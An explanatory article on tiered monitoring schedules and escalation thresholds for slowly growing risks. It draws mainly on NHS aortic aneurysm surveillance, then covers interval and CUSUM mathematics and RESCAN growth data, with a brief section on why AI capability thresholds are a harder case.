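# Tiered monitoring schedules and escalation thresholds for slowly growing risks

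## The parts of a tiered monitoring schedule

A tiered monitoring schedule is a set of rules for managing a risk that grows gradually. People measure the risk at planned times, measure it more often as it nears a dangerous level, and take protective action when it reaches that level. Doctors use such schedules for widened arteries, engineers for fatigue cracks in metal, and geologists for slopes that creep downhill. Since 2023, several developers of AI models have adopted similar rules for abilities that could do serious harm.

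Tiered monitoring schedules have largely the same parts in every field, though the terms differ, and the English surveillance of abdominal aortic aneurysms (AAAs) has nearly all of them. An AAA is a stretch of the aorta, the body's main artery, that has widened because its wall has weakened. A rupture is a life-threatening emergency. The National Health Service (NHS) offers men one ultrasound scan in the year they turn 65 and keeps scanning those whose aneurysm is still too small to repair. According to NHS England's *AAA annual standards 1 April 2024 to 31 March 2025*, clinics carried out 22,931 surveillance scans that year, and 14,696 men were on surveillance at the end of it.

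### When periodic checking makes sense

Checking at intervals suits a risk that grows slowly enough for a check to catch it, when acting at once has serious drawbacks and waiting is safe below some level. Small abdominal aortic aneurysms are an example. NICE's *Abdominal aortic aneurysm* (2020), the national clinical guideline, puts the risk of rupture below 5.5 cm at 0.4% a year. Repair is major surgery, and NHS England's *AAA screening*, the programme's operating guidance, gives the death rate after planned repair as 2.4% in 2013, down from 7% some years earlier. On those figures, the risk of dying from an operation is about the same as the risk of rupture over six years of waiting. The comparison is rough, since the two figures come from different groups of patients and not every rupture kills. Better evidence comes from randomised trials of early surgery against waiting, on which the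 5.5 cm threshold is based.

Waiting also makes sense because doctors can do little else in the meantime. They can help a patient stop smoking and treat his blood pressure, but NICE knows of no treatment short of surgery that stops an aneurysm from growing. If a safe drug did so, there would be little reason to wait for 5.5 cm before using it. Whether a schedule makes sense therefore depends on the protective measure as much as on the risk, and a better measure can remove the need for one. A schedule also fails if the risk can go from harmless to disastrous between two feasible checks. Such a risk needs constant monitoring or protection from the start.

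### The parts, in one schedule

The *monitored quantity* is what people measure at each check to estimate how far the risk has grown. Here it is the largest front-to-back diameter of the aorta on ultrasound, measured from inner wall to inner wall in centimetres to one decimal place. The definition specifies the inner walls because measuring between the outer walls would give a larger number for the same artery. NICE adopted the screening programme's method for the whole NHS so that results from different clinics would be comparable. Diameter is only a proxy for the risk, since no scan measures the chance of rupture directly.

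A *tier* is a band of the monitored quantity with its own checking interval and required response, and the *interval* is the planned time between two checks. The care pathway for the *NHS abdominal aortic aneurysm (AAA) screening programme*, in its version of October 2025, has these tiers:

| Finding | Next scan | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3.0 cm (no aneurysm) | None | Discharge |
| 3.0 to 4.4 cm (small) | In 12 months | Surveillance, with an appointment with a specialist nurse |
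| 4.5 to 5.4 cm (medium) | In 3 months | Closer surveillance, with a nurse appointment on entering the tier |
| 5.5 cm or more (large) | None in the programme | Referral to a vascular surgeon |
| Growth of more than 1 cm in 12 months | None in the programme | Referral to a vascular surgeon |

The NHS leaflet for patients, *Monitoring your medium abdominal aortic aneurysm (AAA)*, repeated the same bands in February 2026. NICE tells the rest of the health service to scan at the same frequency as the programme. However, the evidence for these intervals is thin. When NICE reviewed monitoring, it found no clinical study that compared scanning frequencies and had to rely on a single cost model.

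The *action threshold* is the level at which the main protective measure is due, in this case 5.5 cm. The *alert threshold* is a lower level, here 4.5 cm, at which the action threshold may be reached before the next check, so scans change from yearly to every three months. The *safety buffer* is the gap between the two thresholds. It allows for growth, measurement error and *lead time*, the time needed to confirm a result and put the protective measure in place.

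A man whose aneurysm measures 4.4 cm waits a year for his next scan, and the aneurysm would have to grow by 1.1 cm to reach 5.5 cm before then. An aneurysm that measures 5.4 cm could pass 5.5 cm within weeks. If it grew at 1 cm a year, it would measure about 5.65 cm at the next scan and 5.8 cm after the eight weeks that the programme allows for getting the man to surgery. The action threshold therefore has to be some way below the size at which further delay would be intolerable, because the buffer below 5.5 cm does not cover all the growth that can happen before surgery.

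A *rate trigger* is a rule for escalating because the quantity changed fast, whatever its level. NHS England requires referral when an aneurysm has grown by more than 1 cm in a year. NICE says doctors should consider repair if the aneurysm is larger than 4.0 cm and has grown by more than 1 cm in a year. The *Abdominal aortic aneurysm screening programme standards* apply the trigger to an aorta of 4.0 cm or more that has grown by 1 cm or more. The size conditions make little difference, because an aneurysm measures at least 3.0 cm by definition, so one that has grown by more than 1 cm is larger than 4.0 cm. The rules give different results when growth is exactly 1.0 cm, say from 3.4 to 4.4 cm, which meets the threshold in the standards but not the other two.

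The growth rule changes the outcome only for men whose aneurysm measured 4.3 cm or less a year ago, who are on yearly scans. An aneurysm that measured 4.4 cm or more and has since grown by 1.1 cm is already at least 5.5 cm, so the size rule applies anyway. The growth rule protects men on yearly scans if their aneurysm behaves unlike those for which a yearly interval is safe. It also produces some extra *false alarms*, meaning escalations when the risk has not grown as the rule assumes, because the difference between two readings contains the errors of both.

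That is one reason for the next part, confirmation of a result. Technicians measure each aorta twice, once with the probe lengthwise and once crosswise. A single reading of 5.5 cm or more is enough for referral, but both must be under 3 cm for a man to be cleared at his first scan. A senior colleague should review the images of every newly found small or medium aneurysm within 21 days. Under the standards, a referral for a large aneurysm counts as appropriate if a computed tomography (CT) or magnetic resonance (MRI) scan confirms the size. If repeat imaging shows a size below 5.5 cm, the surgeon keeps the man under observation and does not send him back to the programme.

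Each tier needs a response, a person responsible for it and a deadline. When an aneurysm measures 5.5 cm, the clinic telephones the screening office, whose co-ordinator has one working day to make the referral. The *Abdominal aortic aneurysm screening pathway requirements* allow two weeks from the scan to an appointment with a vascular specialist and eight weeks to treatment. Above 7 cm, the surgeon should try to see the man at the next available clinic. Even then, NICE leaves the decision about surgery to the patient and his doctor together. The same measurement can trigger other responses at different thresholds. A car driver must inform the licensing agency at 6 cm and loses his licence at 6.5 cm until the aneurysm has been treated.

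The last part is the *step-down rule*, the condition for returning to a lower tier or a longer interval. It is deliberately harder to meet than the rule for moving up. A man on three-monthly scans stays on them even if his aorta measures below 4.5 cm. NHS England explains that a change of blood pressure or technician could account for the difference, and that he may well cross 4.5 cm again. Without this rule, measurement noise would move a man near the threshold back and forth between tiers. A man is discharged from surveillance only after three consecutive scans under 3 cm.

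Another possible reason to stop monitoring is that no response is available. A scan does little for a man if no surgeon would operate on him whatever it found. A review of the evidence, *When is it safe for men aged 65 years*, found that a high proportion of people aged 80 and over could not receive an intervention.

### Three ways a schedule can fail

A check may come too late because the interval was too long for the growth that occurred or because the check did not take place when it should have. In England, 12,190 yearly surveillance appointments fell due in 2024–25, according to the *AAA standards report 2024 to 2025*. Clinics offered 98.4% of them within six weeks of the due date, but only 92.3% led to a conclusive scan in that window, so most of the shortfall arose after the invitation went out. A man who misses his yearly scan gets a second appointment within six weeks. If he misses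 that too, he waits for the following year's, which leaves two years between readings. The real interval in any schedule is the time between completed checks, which is sometimes much longer than the planned interval.

A measurement may be wrong, or the technician may not be able to see the aorta at all, which the programme tolerates in up to 3% of first scans. A correct measurement that indicates a different risk than usual is a harder problem, because more careful scanning would not fix it. For example, NICE warns that aneurysms are more likely to rupture in women than in men, so a threshold that suits men may be too high for women.

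A reading above the threshold has no effect unless it reaches somebody who can act on it, and referrals get lost between offices. NHS England guards against this with a "failsafe loop", which opens at a reading of 5.5 cm and closes when the vascular unit's acknowledgement is recorded. That should happen within two working days. Staff will probably forget some steps, so a separate check looks for loops that never closed. The national computer system lists every referral without a receipt, and local staff are supposed to clear that list daily.

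Acting late is a milder form of the same failure, and the standards for it are looser. A local service is rated acceptable if 60% of the men who are fit for surgery and want it have their operation within eight weeks, so up to 40% may wait longer. A safety buffer based on the official lead time, in this or any other field, will therefore be too small.

The UK National Screening Committee's *NHS AAA screening programme proves its effectiveness* (2025) reports that repairs of ruptured aneurysms fell by over two thirds among men in the age group offered screening. It also reports that only Sweden and the UK, the two countries with well-established programmes, showed consistent falls in ruptures over six years. This is encouraging evidence for the English arrangement of finding, watching and repairing aneurysms as a whole, but it cannot show that 4.5 cm is the right threshold or three months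 the right interval. The ten-year review *UK AAA screening programmes* notes that deaths from rupture were already declining as fewer people smoked, so some of the fall would have happened without screening.

### Calendar, event-triggered and continuous monitoring

The schedule described so far sets checks by date, so it misses anything that begins and ends between two checks. If an aneurysm starts to grow quickly the week after a yearly scan, the schedule won't detect the growth until the next scan, 51 weeks later.

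Event-triggered monitoring uses *off-cycle checks*, which are measurements made before their scheduled date because of an event, such as new pain in a patient, an earthquake near a dam or a hard landing by an aircraft. The English arrangements also include them. NICE recommends an immediate bedside ultrasound for anyone with a suspected symptomatic or ruptured aneurysm, and lists symptoms as a reason to consider repair at any size. The leaflet *Monitoring your small abdominal aortic aneurysm (AAA)* tells patients to call an ambulance or go straight to hospital in an emergency, and to mention the aneurysm.

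An event trigger misses silent growth, and most aneurysms cause no symptoms that would send anyone to a doctor. It also depends on someone recognising the event. According to NICE, non-specialists commonly fail to diagnose a ruptured aneurysm, even though it can cause symptoms as obvious as back pain and collapse. Event triggers therefore work better as a supplement to scheduled checks than as a replacement for them.

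Continuous monitoring removes the gap between checks by keeping a sensor on the slope or machine that reports all the time. It still misses changes in places without a sensor and in quantities the sensor does not measure. It can also produce too many false alarms. If noise alone pushes one reading in a thousand over the threshold, that hardly matters with one reading a year. But a sensor that takes an independent reading every minute would average more than one false alarm a day, and people soon stop responding to an alarm like that. Operators can require several high readings in a row, but this delays the warning. Somebody must also be on duty to receive the data. For an artery that widens over years, the extra readings would add little.

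### Why AI capabilities are a harder case

Dangerous capabilities of AI models, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems, seem at first to meet the conditions for periodic checking. They have grown from one generation of models to the next. Strict safeguards are expensive and get in the way of legitimate users, and a weak enough model can do little harm without them. So developers have set thresholds for these capabilities and promised to test models for them at specified points.

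A model's capability has no single measurement comparable to a diameter. Developers run many tests, each of which captures part of the capability, and must either judge the results as a whole or combine them into a *composite index*, one score computed from several measurements. A test can also reach *saturation*, the state in which models score so near the maximum that it no longer registers growth, like an ultrasound that could not read above 5 cm. Results also depend on *elicitation*, the effort made in a test to bring out a model's full ability, because too little of it makes a capable model look weak.

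AI capabilities can also grow in jumps. An aneurysm passes through 5.0 cm on its way to 5.5 cm, but a newly trained model can be above a threshold that its predecessor was well below, and better tools or prompting can make an existing model more capable after its tests are over. Developers also lack thousands of earlier cases with records of both the measurement and the harm that followed. The NHS could choose a yearly scan for small aneurysms because it knew roughly how fast they grow and how often they rupture, whereas the equivalent figures for AI capabilities are in dispute.

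## The mathematics of intervals, thresholds and rate triggers

A checking interval is short enough if the monitored quantity cannot reach a dangerous level before someone has taken the next reading and put the protective measure in place. The longest safe interval depends on how far the quantity is from that level, how fast it grows and how long the response takes. The calculation is simple when the growth rate is known and the readings are perfect. Most of the mathematics deals with growth that varies and readings that contain errors.

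### The simplest rule

Let *x* be the latest reading, *L* the level that the quantity must not pass, *g* the fastest plausible growth per year, *T* the interval and *R* the lead time. By the time the protective measure is in place, the quantity could have grown to *x* + *g*(*T* + *R*). Keeping this at or below *L* requires

*T* + *R* ≤ (*L* − *x*) / *g*

Suppose a lesion measures 45 mm, must not exceed 55 mm and could grow by 7 mm a year. It could reach the limit in 10/7 years, or about 17 months. If the response takes two months, the next check has to come within 15 months.

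The same formula gives the alert threshold. If checks are yearly and the response takes two months, the lesion could grow by about 8.2 mm before the response is complete, so any lesion above 46.8 mm needs a shorter interval. The 8.2 mm is the safety buffer, and planners who expect readings to be up to 4 mm too low would add another 4 mm to it. If they have already lowered the action threshold to allow for the lead time, they should use that threshold as *L* and leave out *R* to avoid counting the lead time twice.

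The weak point is the choice of growth rate, *g*. If planners use the fastest growth ever recorded, everyone is checked as often as that one extreme case requires. If they use a lower value, some lesions will grow too fast for the schedule, and the formula can't be used to estimate how many.

### Setting the interval by probability

Under a better rule, planners first set a tolerance, the chance they will accept of missing a threshold crossing between checks. They then choose the longest interval that keeps the chance below that tolerance.

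The following example uses invented numbers. The action threshold is 55 mm, which already allows for lead time. Lesions grow by 3 mm a year on average, with a standard deviation (SD) of 2 mm a year between people. The SD measures spread. In a normal, bell-shaped distribution, about two thirds of values lie within one SD of the average. Measurement error has an SD of 2 mm, and the tolerance is 5%.

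After *T* years, a lesion that measured 45 mm will on average have reached 45 + 3*T*. Two things make its true size uncertain, the error in today's reading (SD 2) and the person's own growth rate (SD 2*T* after *T* years). Independent uncertainties combine by adding their squares, so the total SD is √(4 + 4*T*²). Only 5% of a normal distribution lies more than 1.645 SDs above its average, which gives the condition

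45 + 3*T* + 1.645 × √(4 + 4*T*²) ≤ 55

The left side is 52.7 at one year, which is below the threshold, and 55.4 at a year and a half, which is above it. The longest acceptable interval is 1.42 years, or 17 months. For a lesion that measured 50 mm, it is 0.46 years, or five and a half months. The distance to the threshold is half as large, but the interval is two thirds shorter because measurement error takes up about 3.3 mm of that distance in both cases.

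Nobody runs a clinic with a different interval for every millimetre. Planners can instead pick a few convenient intervals and work out the highest reading at which each one still meets the tolerance:

| Interval | Highest reading that keeps the chance of passing 55 mm within 5% |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 41.6 mm |
| 1 year | 47.3 mm |
| 6 months | 49.8 mm |
| 3 months | 50.9 mm |

These tiers follow from the rule alone. Above 51.7 mm, no interval is short enough, because measurement error alone leaves more than a 5% chance that the lesion is already past 55 mm. The choice is then between acting and measuring again. Averaging two independent readings cuts the error to 1.4 mm and raises that limit to 52.7 mm.

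The interval is sensitive to the tolerance, especially near the threshold. Lowering the tolerance from 5% to 1% shortens the interval from 17 months to 13 at 45 mm, and from five and a half months to under six weeks at 50 mm. The tolerance also applies to each interval separately, so a person who spends years near the top of a tier faces the risk repeatedly. But a person can cross the threshold without coming to harm, so a planner who believes the threshold is cautious can reasonably tolerate more crossings.

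*Making predictions from complex longitudinal data, with application to planning monitoring intervals* (Sweeting and Thompson, 2012) develops a rule of this kind for aneurysm screening. It limits the chance that the next *reading* will be 55 mm or more, which is stricter for lesions near the threshold because that reading also has measurement error. Applying this limit to the invented example would cut the interval at 50 mm to about six weeks. On real scans, a 1% limit gave intervals of 2.5 years after a reading of 35 mm and five months after one of 45 mm. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Abdominal Aortic Aneurysm Growth Rate* calculates intervals for Spanish patients with limits of 1% and 5%.

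Sweeting and Thompson tried to predict when each lesion would reach the threshold, so that the next check could be booked shortly before, but found the predictions too imprecise to use. For a man with a single reading of 50 mm, their basic model predicted a crossing in two years, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 39 years. The same model did produce a usable estimate of the probability that he would measure 55 mm or more after one year, which was 23%.

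One of their four models put that probability at 35%, mainly because, unlike the other three, it did not allow for a statistical effect called shrinkage. If most people's aneurysms are much smaller than 50 mm, a reading of 50 mm is more likely to be too high than too low, so the best estimate of the true size is a little under 50 mm. The invented example ignores shrinkage, so its intervals for high readings are somewhat shorter than they need to be.

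### When growth is exponential

Many quantities grow by a constant percentage instead of a constant amount. A fatigue crack tends to speed up as it lengthens, and so does anything that multiplies. The time left then depends on the number of doublings left. If *D* is the shortest plausible doubling time, the simple rule becomes

*T* + *R* ≤ *D* × log₂(*L* / *x*)

where log₂(*L* / *x*) is the number of times *x* must double to reach *L*. Suppose that the threshold is 100 and the quantity doubles every six months. At 12.5 it has three doublings and 18 months left. At 50 it has only six months, although it is still just halfway to the threshold. Someone who had watched it rise from 25 to 50 over the past six months and drew a straight line through the two readings would expect it to take another year.

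The safety buffer is therefore a ratio. Suppose the danger level is 100 and the quantity doubles every six months. With checks every three months and a lead time of three months, it can double once before the response is in place, so the alert threshold has to be 50. Each additional six months of lead time halves that threshold. If the doubling time could be as short as four months, the original threshold of 50 falls to about 35.

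To apply the probabilistic rule to exponential growth, planners take the logarithm of every reading, which turns the growth curve into a straight line, and do the earlier calculation in doublings instead of millimetres. They also have to decide which quantity doubles. *Investigation of commonly used aortic aneurysm growth rate metrics* (Abell-Hart, Hajagos and colleagues, 2023) modelled the excess over a normal aortic diameter of 2 cm as growing exponentially. In that model, going from 45 to 55 mm takes about half a doubling, since the excess rises from 25 to 35 mm. If the whole diameter grew exponentially, the same step would take less than a third of a doubling.

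Fitting a straight line to accelerating growth makes monitoring intervals too long. Abell-Hart and colleagues withheld each patient's last aneurysm measurement and predicted it from earlier ones, and all their linear models underestimated it, by about a millimetre on average. That error is small for an aneurysm forecast a few years ahead, but it would be much larger for something that doubles several times between forecast and outcome.

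### Why rate triggers are noisy

If the two readings behind a rate trigger each have an error SD of 2 mm, the difference between them has an error SD of √(2² + 2²), or 2.8 mm. *Dynamic Loading*, a paper on what drives aneurysm growth, uses the same √2 in its error analysis. The yearly rate is the difference divided by the number of years between the readings, so a short gap magnifies the error.

The table gives the chance that a lesion that is not growing at all appears to be growing by at least 10 mm a year, if errors are normally distributed:

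| Time between readings | Change equivalent to 10 mm a year | Chance from measurement error alone |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.5 mm | 19% |
| 6 months | 5 mm | 4% |
| 1 year | 10 mm | 0.02% |

The annual rate is the same in every row, but a false alarm is almost 200 times as likely over six months as over a year. A rate trigger therefore needs a stated time window, which is 12 months in the English aneurysm programme. A doctor who saw 2.5 mm of growth after three months and multiplied by four to get an annual rate of 10 mm would be using a quite different rule.

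False alarms also accumulate with repeated checks. If a clinic checked 100 unchanging lesions every six months for five years and escalated whenever a reading was at least 5 mm above the previous one, it could expect about 38 false alarms.

Because real lesions do grow, an apparent burst of growth is easier to mistake for a real one. In the invented population, where growth averages 3 mm a year, about 12% of people would show 5 mm or more of apparent growth in six months. Shrinkage applies to rates as it does to sizes, so the best estimate for someone who showed exactly 5 mm is a true rate of 3.8 mm a year, hardly above average. Growth of 10 mm over a full year is better evidence, but the best estimate is still only 5.3 mm a year.

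Rate triggers are still worth keeping, mainly as a safeguard against cases that the growth model leaves out. These estimates assume that every lesion's growth rate comes from one bell curve, in which a true rate of 10 mm a year is almost impossible. If a few lesions behave differently, for example because of an infection, a large change is much stronger evidence of fast growth than the bell curve implies.

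Lengthening the window reduces the error more than adding readings within it. Over one year, a straight line fitted to five evenly spaced readings has an error of 2.5 mm a year, against 2.8 for the first and last readings alone. Two readings taken two years apart have an error of only 1.4, but the longer window delays the warning. The error can also hide growth as easily as exaggerate it, so a lesion growing at 10 mm a year has only an even chance of setting off a 10 mm trigger at its first yearly comparison.

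Another remedy is to use data from other patients when estimating each patient's growth rate. Abell-Hart and colleagues removed one reading per patient and recalculated the rates. When they fitted each patient separately, some estimates rose by more than 1 cm a year. Estimates from models that pooled data across patients changed much less. In forecasts, pooling cut the linear model's average squared error from about 0.75 to 0.30 cm², but the median error stayed at about 3 mm. Pooling mostly prevents the occasional very bad estimate, which makes it valuable for a rule triggered by extreme values.

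### Shewhart charts and the CUSUM

A level threshold uses only the latest reading and a simple rate trigger uses only two, so neither uses the rest of the record. Factory engineers faced this problem when checking whether a machine had drifted out of adjustment. In the 1920s, Walter Shewhart of Bell Labs introduced a chart with a centre line at the normal average and limits three standard deviations above and below it. A reading outside the limits raises an alarm.

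Engineers judge such charts by their *average run length*, the average number of readings until an alarm. A good chart rarely raises an alarm when nothing has changed but raises one soon after a change. On a Shewhart chart with normal errors, 0.27% of readings fall outside the limits by chance, so a false alarm comes once in 370 readings on average. A risk that matters only when it rises needs no lower limit, and removing that limit doubles the average to 741 readings (Maghsoodloo, 2013, *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts*).

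If the average rises by one SD, a reading has to be two SDs above the new average to cross the upper limit. That happens about 2.3% of the time, so it takes 44 readings on average to detect the change. Each reading looks normal by itself, even when nearly all of them are above the old average.

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up this kind of evidence. For upward changes the formula is

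*C*ₙ = max(0, *C*ₙ₋₁ + *z*ₙ − *k*)

Here *z*ₙ is the latest reading's distance from the expected value in SDs, *C*ₙ is the running total and *k* is an allowance that the user subtracts at each reading. The total starts at zero and triggers an alarm when it exceeds a limit *h*. Bourazas (2026) explains the formula step by step in *Statistical Process Control*. A plain sum of deviations wanders further from zero even when nothing has changed. Subtracting *k* pulls the sum down, so only a real and lasting rise can push it up. Resetting negative totals to zero stops a long run of good readings from hiding a later change. The best *k* is half the shift the user wants to detect, so 0.5 for a shift of one SD.

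*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* works through simulated readings with a normal average of 50 and an SD of 5. After the seventh reading the average rises to about 56.5. With *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5, the calculation runs as follows:

| Reading | Value | SDs above 50 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 52.5 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 59.8 | 1.95 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 59.5 | 1.89 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 59.3 | 1.86 | 4.35 |
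| 11 | 55.7 | 1.14 | 4.98 |
| 12 | 57.2 | 1.43 | 5.91 |

At reading 8, for example, the total is 0.14 + 1.95 − 0.5 = 1.59. The alarm comes at reading 12, the fifth after the change. No reading reaches the upper Shewhart limit of 65, so a Shewhart chart would not have signalled the change. The CUSUM is less reliable for estimating when a change began. The usual estimate is the reading after the total was last zero. Here that is reading 2, which is six readings too early.

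Over many such series, the average run lengths are:

| Rise in the average | Shewhart chart | CUSUM (*k* = 0.5, *h* = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 SD | 155 | 38 |
| 1 SD | 43.9 | 10.4 |
| 2 SDs | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 SDs | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The CUSUM detects a shift of one SD four times as fast as the Shewhart chart and gives fewer false alarms. The Shewhart chart is slightly faster for large jumps, so many users run both. The exponentially weighted moving average, a running average that gives recent readings more weight, performs much like the CUSUM.

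The limit *h* sets the balance between false alarms and delay. An approximation that Bourazas gives implies that raising *h* from 5 to 6 makes false alarms almost three times as rare and adds only about two readings to the time needed to detect a one-SD shift. He also cites a proof that no chart with the same false-alarm rate detects the chosen shift faster. Users can speed up detection after a repair by starting the total at *h*/2 instead of zero. If the repair has not worked, this cuts the average delay for a one-SD shift from 10.4 readings to 6.35. It shortens the average run before a false alarm only from 465 readings to 430.

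Run lengths are measured in readings, however, and ten readings take ten minutes on a sensor that reports every minute but ten years in a clinic that scans yearly. The CUSUM is therefore most useful where readings are cheap and frequent. It also needs an expected value to compare each reading with. A lesion that normally grows has no fixed average, so CUSUM users would have to chart the difference between each reading and the growth model's forecast.

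### What checks cost and what they save

The probabilistic rule starts from a given tolerance, but in 1963 the mathematicians Richard Barlow, Larry Hunter and Frank Proschan derived the checking times from costs. They considered equipment that can fail without anyone noticing, such as a standby generator. Each check costs money, and so does every day a failure goes undetected, so the best schedule minimises the expected total cost.

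The simplest case has a constant failure rate *λ* and equal intervals *T*. If a check costs *a*, checking costs *a*/*T* per year. A failure happens on average halfway between two checks, so it goes undetected for *T*/2, as *Maintenance Theory of Reliability* also derives. If an undetected failure costs *b* per year, the expected loss is *λbT*/2 per year. The sum of the two costs is smallest at

*T* = √(2*a* / *λb*)

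With invented figures of $100 per check, a 2% failure rate per year and a loss of $10,000 per undetected year, the best interval is one year and the total cost is $200 a year. The best interval is inversely proportional to the square root of the failure rate, so it only halves when the failure rate quadruples. Checking twice as often or half as often would raise the cost to $250 a year, so the choice between ten months and twelve rarely matters much on this model.

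Equipment that wears out needs more frequent checks as it ages. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* simplifies the calculation by assuming that checks are frequent enough to be described by a density, the number of checks per unit of time. When the loss is proportional to how long a failure goes undetected, this density should rise with the square root of the current failure rate. For cases in which the probability of failure is unknown, the paper also gives a minimax solution, the schedule with the lowest worst-case expected cost.

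Nakagawa (1980) instead timed the standby generator's checks so that the probability of its having already failed never exceeds a set limit, which is the tolerance rule again. At a 2% annual failure rate, a 1% limit means a check every six months, twice as often as the invented costs would justify. An organisation that picks a tolerance implicitly puts a price on failure, whether or not it has worked out that price.

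The *delay-time model* accounts for the fact that most hazards give some warning before they do harm. In the model, a defect first becomes detectable and then, after a delay, causes a failure. A check prevents the failure only if the check happens during the delay. Tony Christer introduced the idea in the 1970s, and Christer and Waller (1984) extended it to factories in *Delay Time Models of Industrial Inspection Maintenance Problems*.

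If the delay between a defect becoming detectable and causing a failure were always exactly two years, yearly checks would catch every defect, and checks every three years would miss a third of them. But real delays vary. If they follow an exponential distribution with the same average, yearly checks miss 21% of defects and six-monthly checks miss 12%, because many delays are shorter than the interval between checks. The average delay is therefore a poor guide to how often to check.

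In the basic model, a check always finds any defect present. If each check instead misses one defect in five, and errors are independent, two checks within the delay miss one in 25. This is the argument for setting the interval at no more than half the shortest expected delay. *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* gives an exact solution for tests that can err and take time to carry out. Another common assumption, according to *Condition based maintenance policies under imperfect maintenance at scheduled and unscheduled opportunities* (2019), is that maintenance makes the equipment as good as new. If it does not, returning to the longest interval after each repair will leave too much time between checks.

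### Setting the next check from the last result

A tiered schedule adjusts the inspection interval to the last reading in a few coarse steps, while more recent models adjust it continuously. *A dependent complex degrading system with non-periodic inspection times* (2024) uses the worst wear found at one inspection to set the date of the next, subject to a minimum time for preparation. The operator replaces the system early if wear has passed a preventive threshold, and the paper optimises that threshold and the inspection times together to minimise cost. It makes sense to set them together because an operator who inspects often can let wear go further before replacing anything.

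*Dynamic Inspection Planning for Systems with Individually Repairable Components* (2019) recalculates the interval after every inspection. In its example of three components that must all work, the best interval is 3.3 time units when all are new and very short when all are close to failure. The fastest-wearing component has the most influence on the next inspection date.

How much an adaptive schedule saves depends on what it is compared with. *Coating Breakdown Prediction for Ships and Inspection Planning* (2026) compares current practice with the best fixed interval and with a flexible schedule for each group of compartments. The flexible schedule was cheapest and needed fewer inspections early in a ship's life, but the best fixed interval also saved a good deal over current practice. Some of the benefit credited to adaptive schedules may therefore come from choosing a better interval.

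In one medical version, the schedule stays fixed and doctors decide whether to skip an appointment. Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating optimal tailored active surveillance strategy under interval censoring*, studied men with low-grade prostate cancer who have repeated biopsies, which can cause infection and bleeding. Their method uses each man's latest data to decide whether he needs the next biopsy. It weighs progressions caught against unnecessary biopsies by setting *r*, the number of unnecessary biopsies that is acceptable for each progression found. In effect, a man should have the biopsy if his chance of progression exceeds 1/(1 + *r*). If nine unnecessary biopsies are acceptable, the cut-off is 10%. Doctors and patients can discuss what value of *r* is acceptable.

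### What the results assume

All these results depend on knowing the growth law. Even for aneurysms, researchers disagree about whether growth is linear or exponential. *Forecasting Patient-Specific Abdominal Aortic Aneurysm Geometry with Mixed-Effects Models* cites a study in which 70% of small aneurysms grew linearly, 4% exponentially and 3% intermittently, while the rest fitted no category. The interval also depends on how much growth rates vary between people. If the SD between people in the worked example were 3 mm a year instead of 2, the interval at 45 mm would drop from 17 months to 14.

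Sudden jumps are a bigger problem for the calculation. Suppose a lesion has a 10% chance each year of jumping past the threshold from any size. The chance that it has crossed the threshold then reaches the 5% tolerance in about six months, however small the last reading was, so tiers based on size serve little purpose. Newly trained AI models can pose the same problem.

Measurements also have to be accurate and stable. If a scanner always reads 3 mm too low, a reading of 45 mm means a true size of 48 mm, and the interval in the worked example should be less than 11 months instead of 17. This constant error doesn't affect a rate trigger, because it cancels out when one reading is subtracted from another. But switching to an accurate scanner would add 3 mm of false growth between the two readings.

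Errors may also be larger, or more correlated with each other, than the formulas assume. Sweeting and Thompson found that large errors were more common in real scans than a normal distribution predicts. With the error distribution they estimated and the same 2 mm SD, a lesion that is not growing would appear to grow 10 mm in a year more than ten times as often as the 0.02% given above. Bourazas shows that, on a CUSUM, a correlation of 0.5 between successive readings cuts the run length between false alarms from 200 to 38.

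Most of the formulas assume a single quantity. Planners can extend them to several only if they know how the quantities combine. In *Dynamic Inspection Planning*, the component closest to failure can force an early inspection when every component must work. When one working component is enough, a single new component allows a long interval, even if the other is nearly worn out. To calculate either interval, the planner needs a failure threshold for each component and a rule for when the whole system fails, and AI developers have agreed on neither for dangerous capabilities.

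## What growth records show about checking intervals

The formulas for setting an interval require two figures: how fast the monitored quantity grows and how much that rate varies from case to case. For aneurysms, both come from the scans of people already under surveillance. Before 2013 nobody had pooled enough of these records to settle how often to scan, and countries chose very different schedules. A man with a 5.2 cm aneurysm would wait a year for his next scan in Denmark or New Zealand, six months in the United States and three months in England or Sweden.

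### The RESCAN study

Thompson, Brown and colleagues (2013), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the growth and rupture rates*, list those schedules and report on RESCAN, the largest attempt to replace them with something better founded. They began with published averages, which were little help because average growth ranged from −0.33 to 3.95 mm a year across 15 studies and few papers reported how much patients differed.

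The team collected the individual records behind 18 studies in Europe, North America and Australia. The journal version covers 15,471 people, 13,728 of them men, according to Vascular News' *Number and frequency of surveillance scans for small aneurysms can be reduced*. They entered surveillance between 1983 and 2008, and the studies followed them for about four years on average.

The team analysed the scans with a random-effects model, in which each patient has his own starting size and growth rate, and both follow a bell curve across patients. Each reading is a point on that patient's growth line plus a random measurement error. Like the pooled models described earlier, the RESCAN model uses everyone's scans to estimate each patient's growth. Fitting a separate straight line to each patient can give growth estimates up to 40% higher than this model does. The team ran the model on each study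 separately and then pooled the results.

They also needed to know what risk was acceptable, so they asked a group of men under surveillance in Leicestershire. All of them accepted a 10% chance of reaching 5.5 cm before the next scan. Some would have accepted 20%, since 5.5 cm means a referral and not necessarily an operation. For rupture they settled on 1%, although some would have tolerated 2 or 3%. The pooled results were:

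| Diameter | Average growth per year, men | Time to a 10% chance of passing 5.5 cm, men | Time to a 1% chance of rupture, men | Time to a 1% chance of rupture, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 cm | 1.3 mm | 7.4 years | 8.5 years | 3.5 years |
| 3.5 cm | 1.9 mm | 5.0 years | 5.5 years | 2.1 years |
| 4.0 cm | 2.4 mm | 3.2 years | 3.5 years | 1.4 years |
| 4.5 cm | 3.0 mm | 1.8 years | 2.2 years | 0.9 years |
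| 5.0 cm | 3.6 mm | 0.7 years | 1.4 years | 0.7 years |

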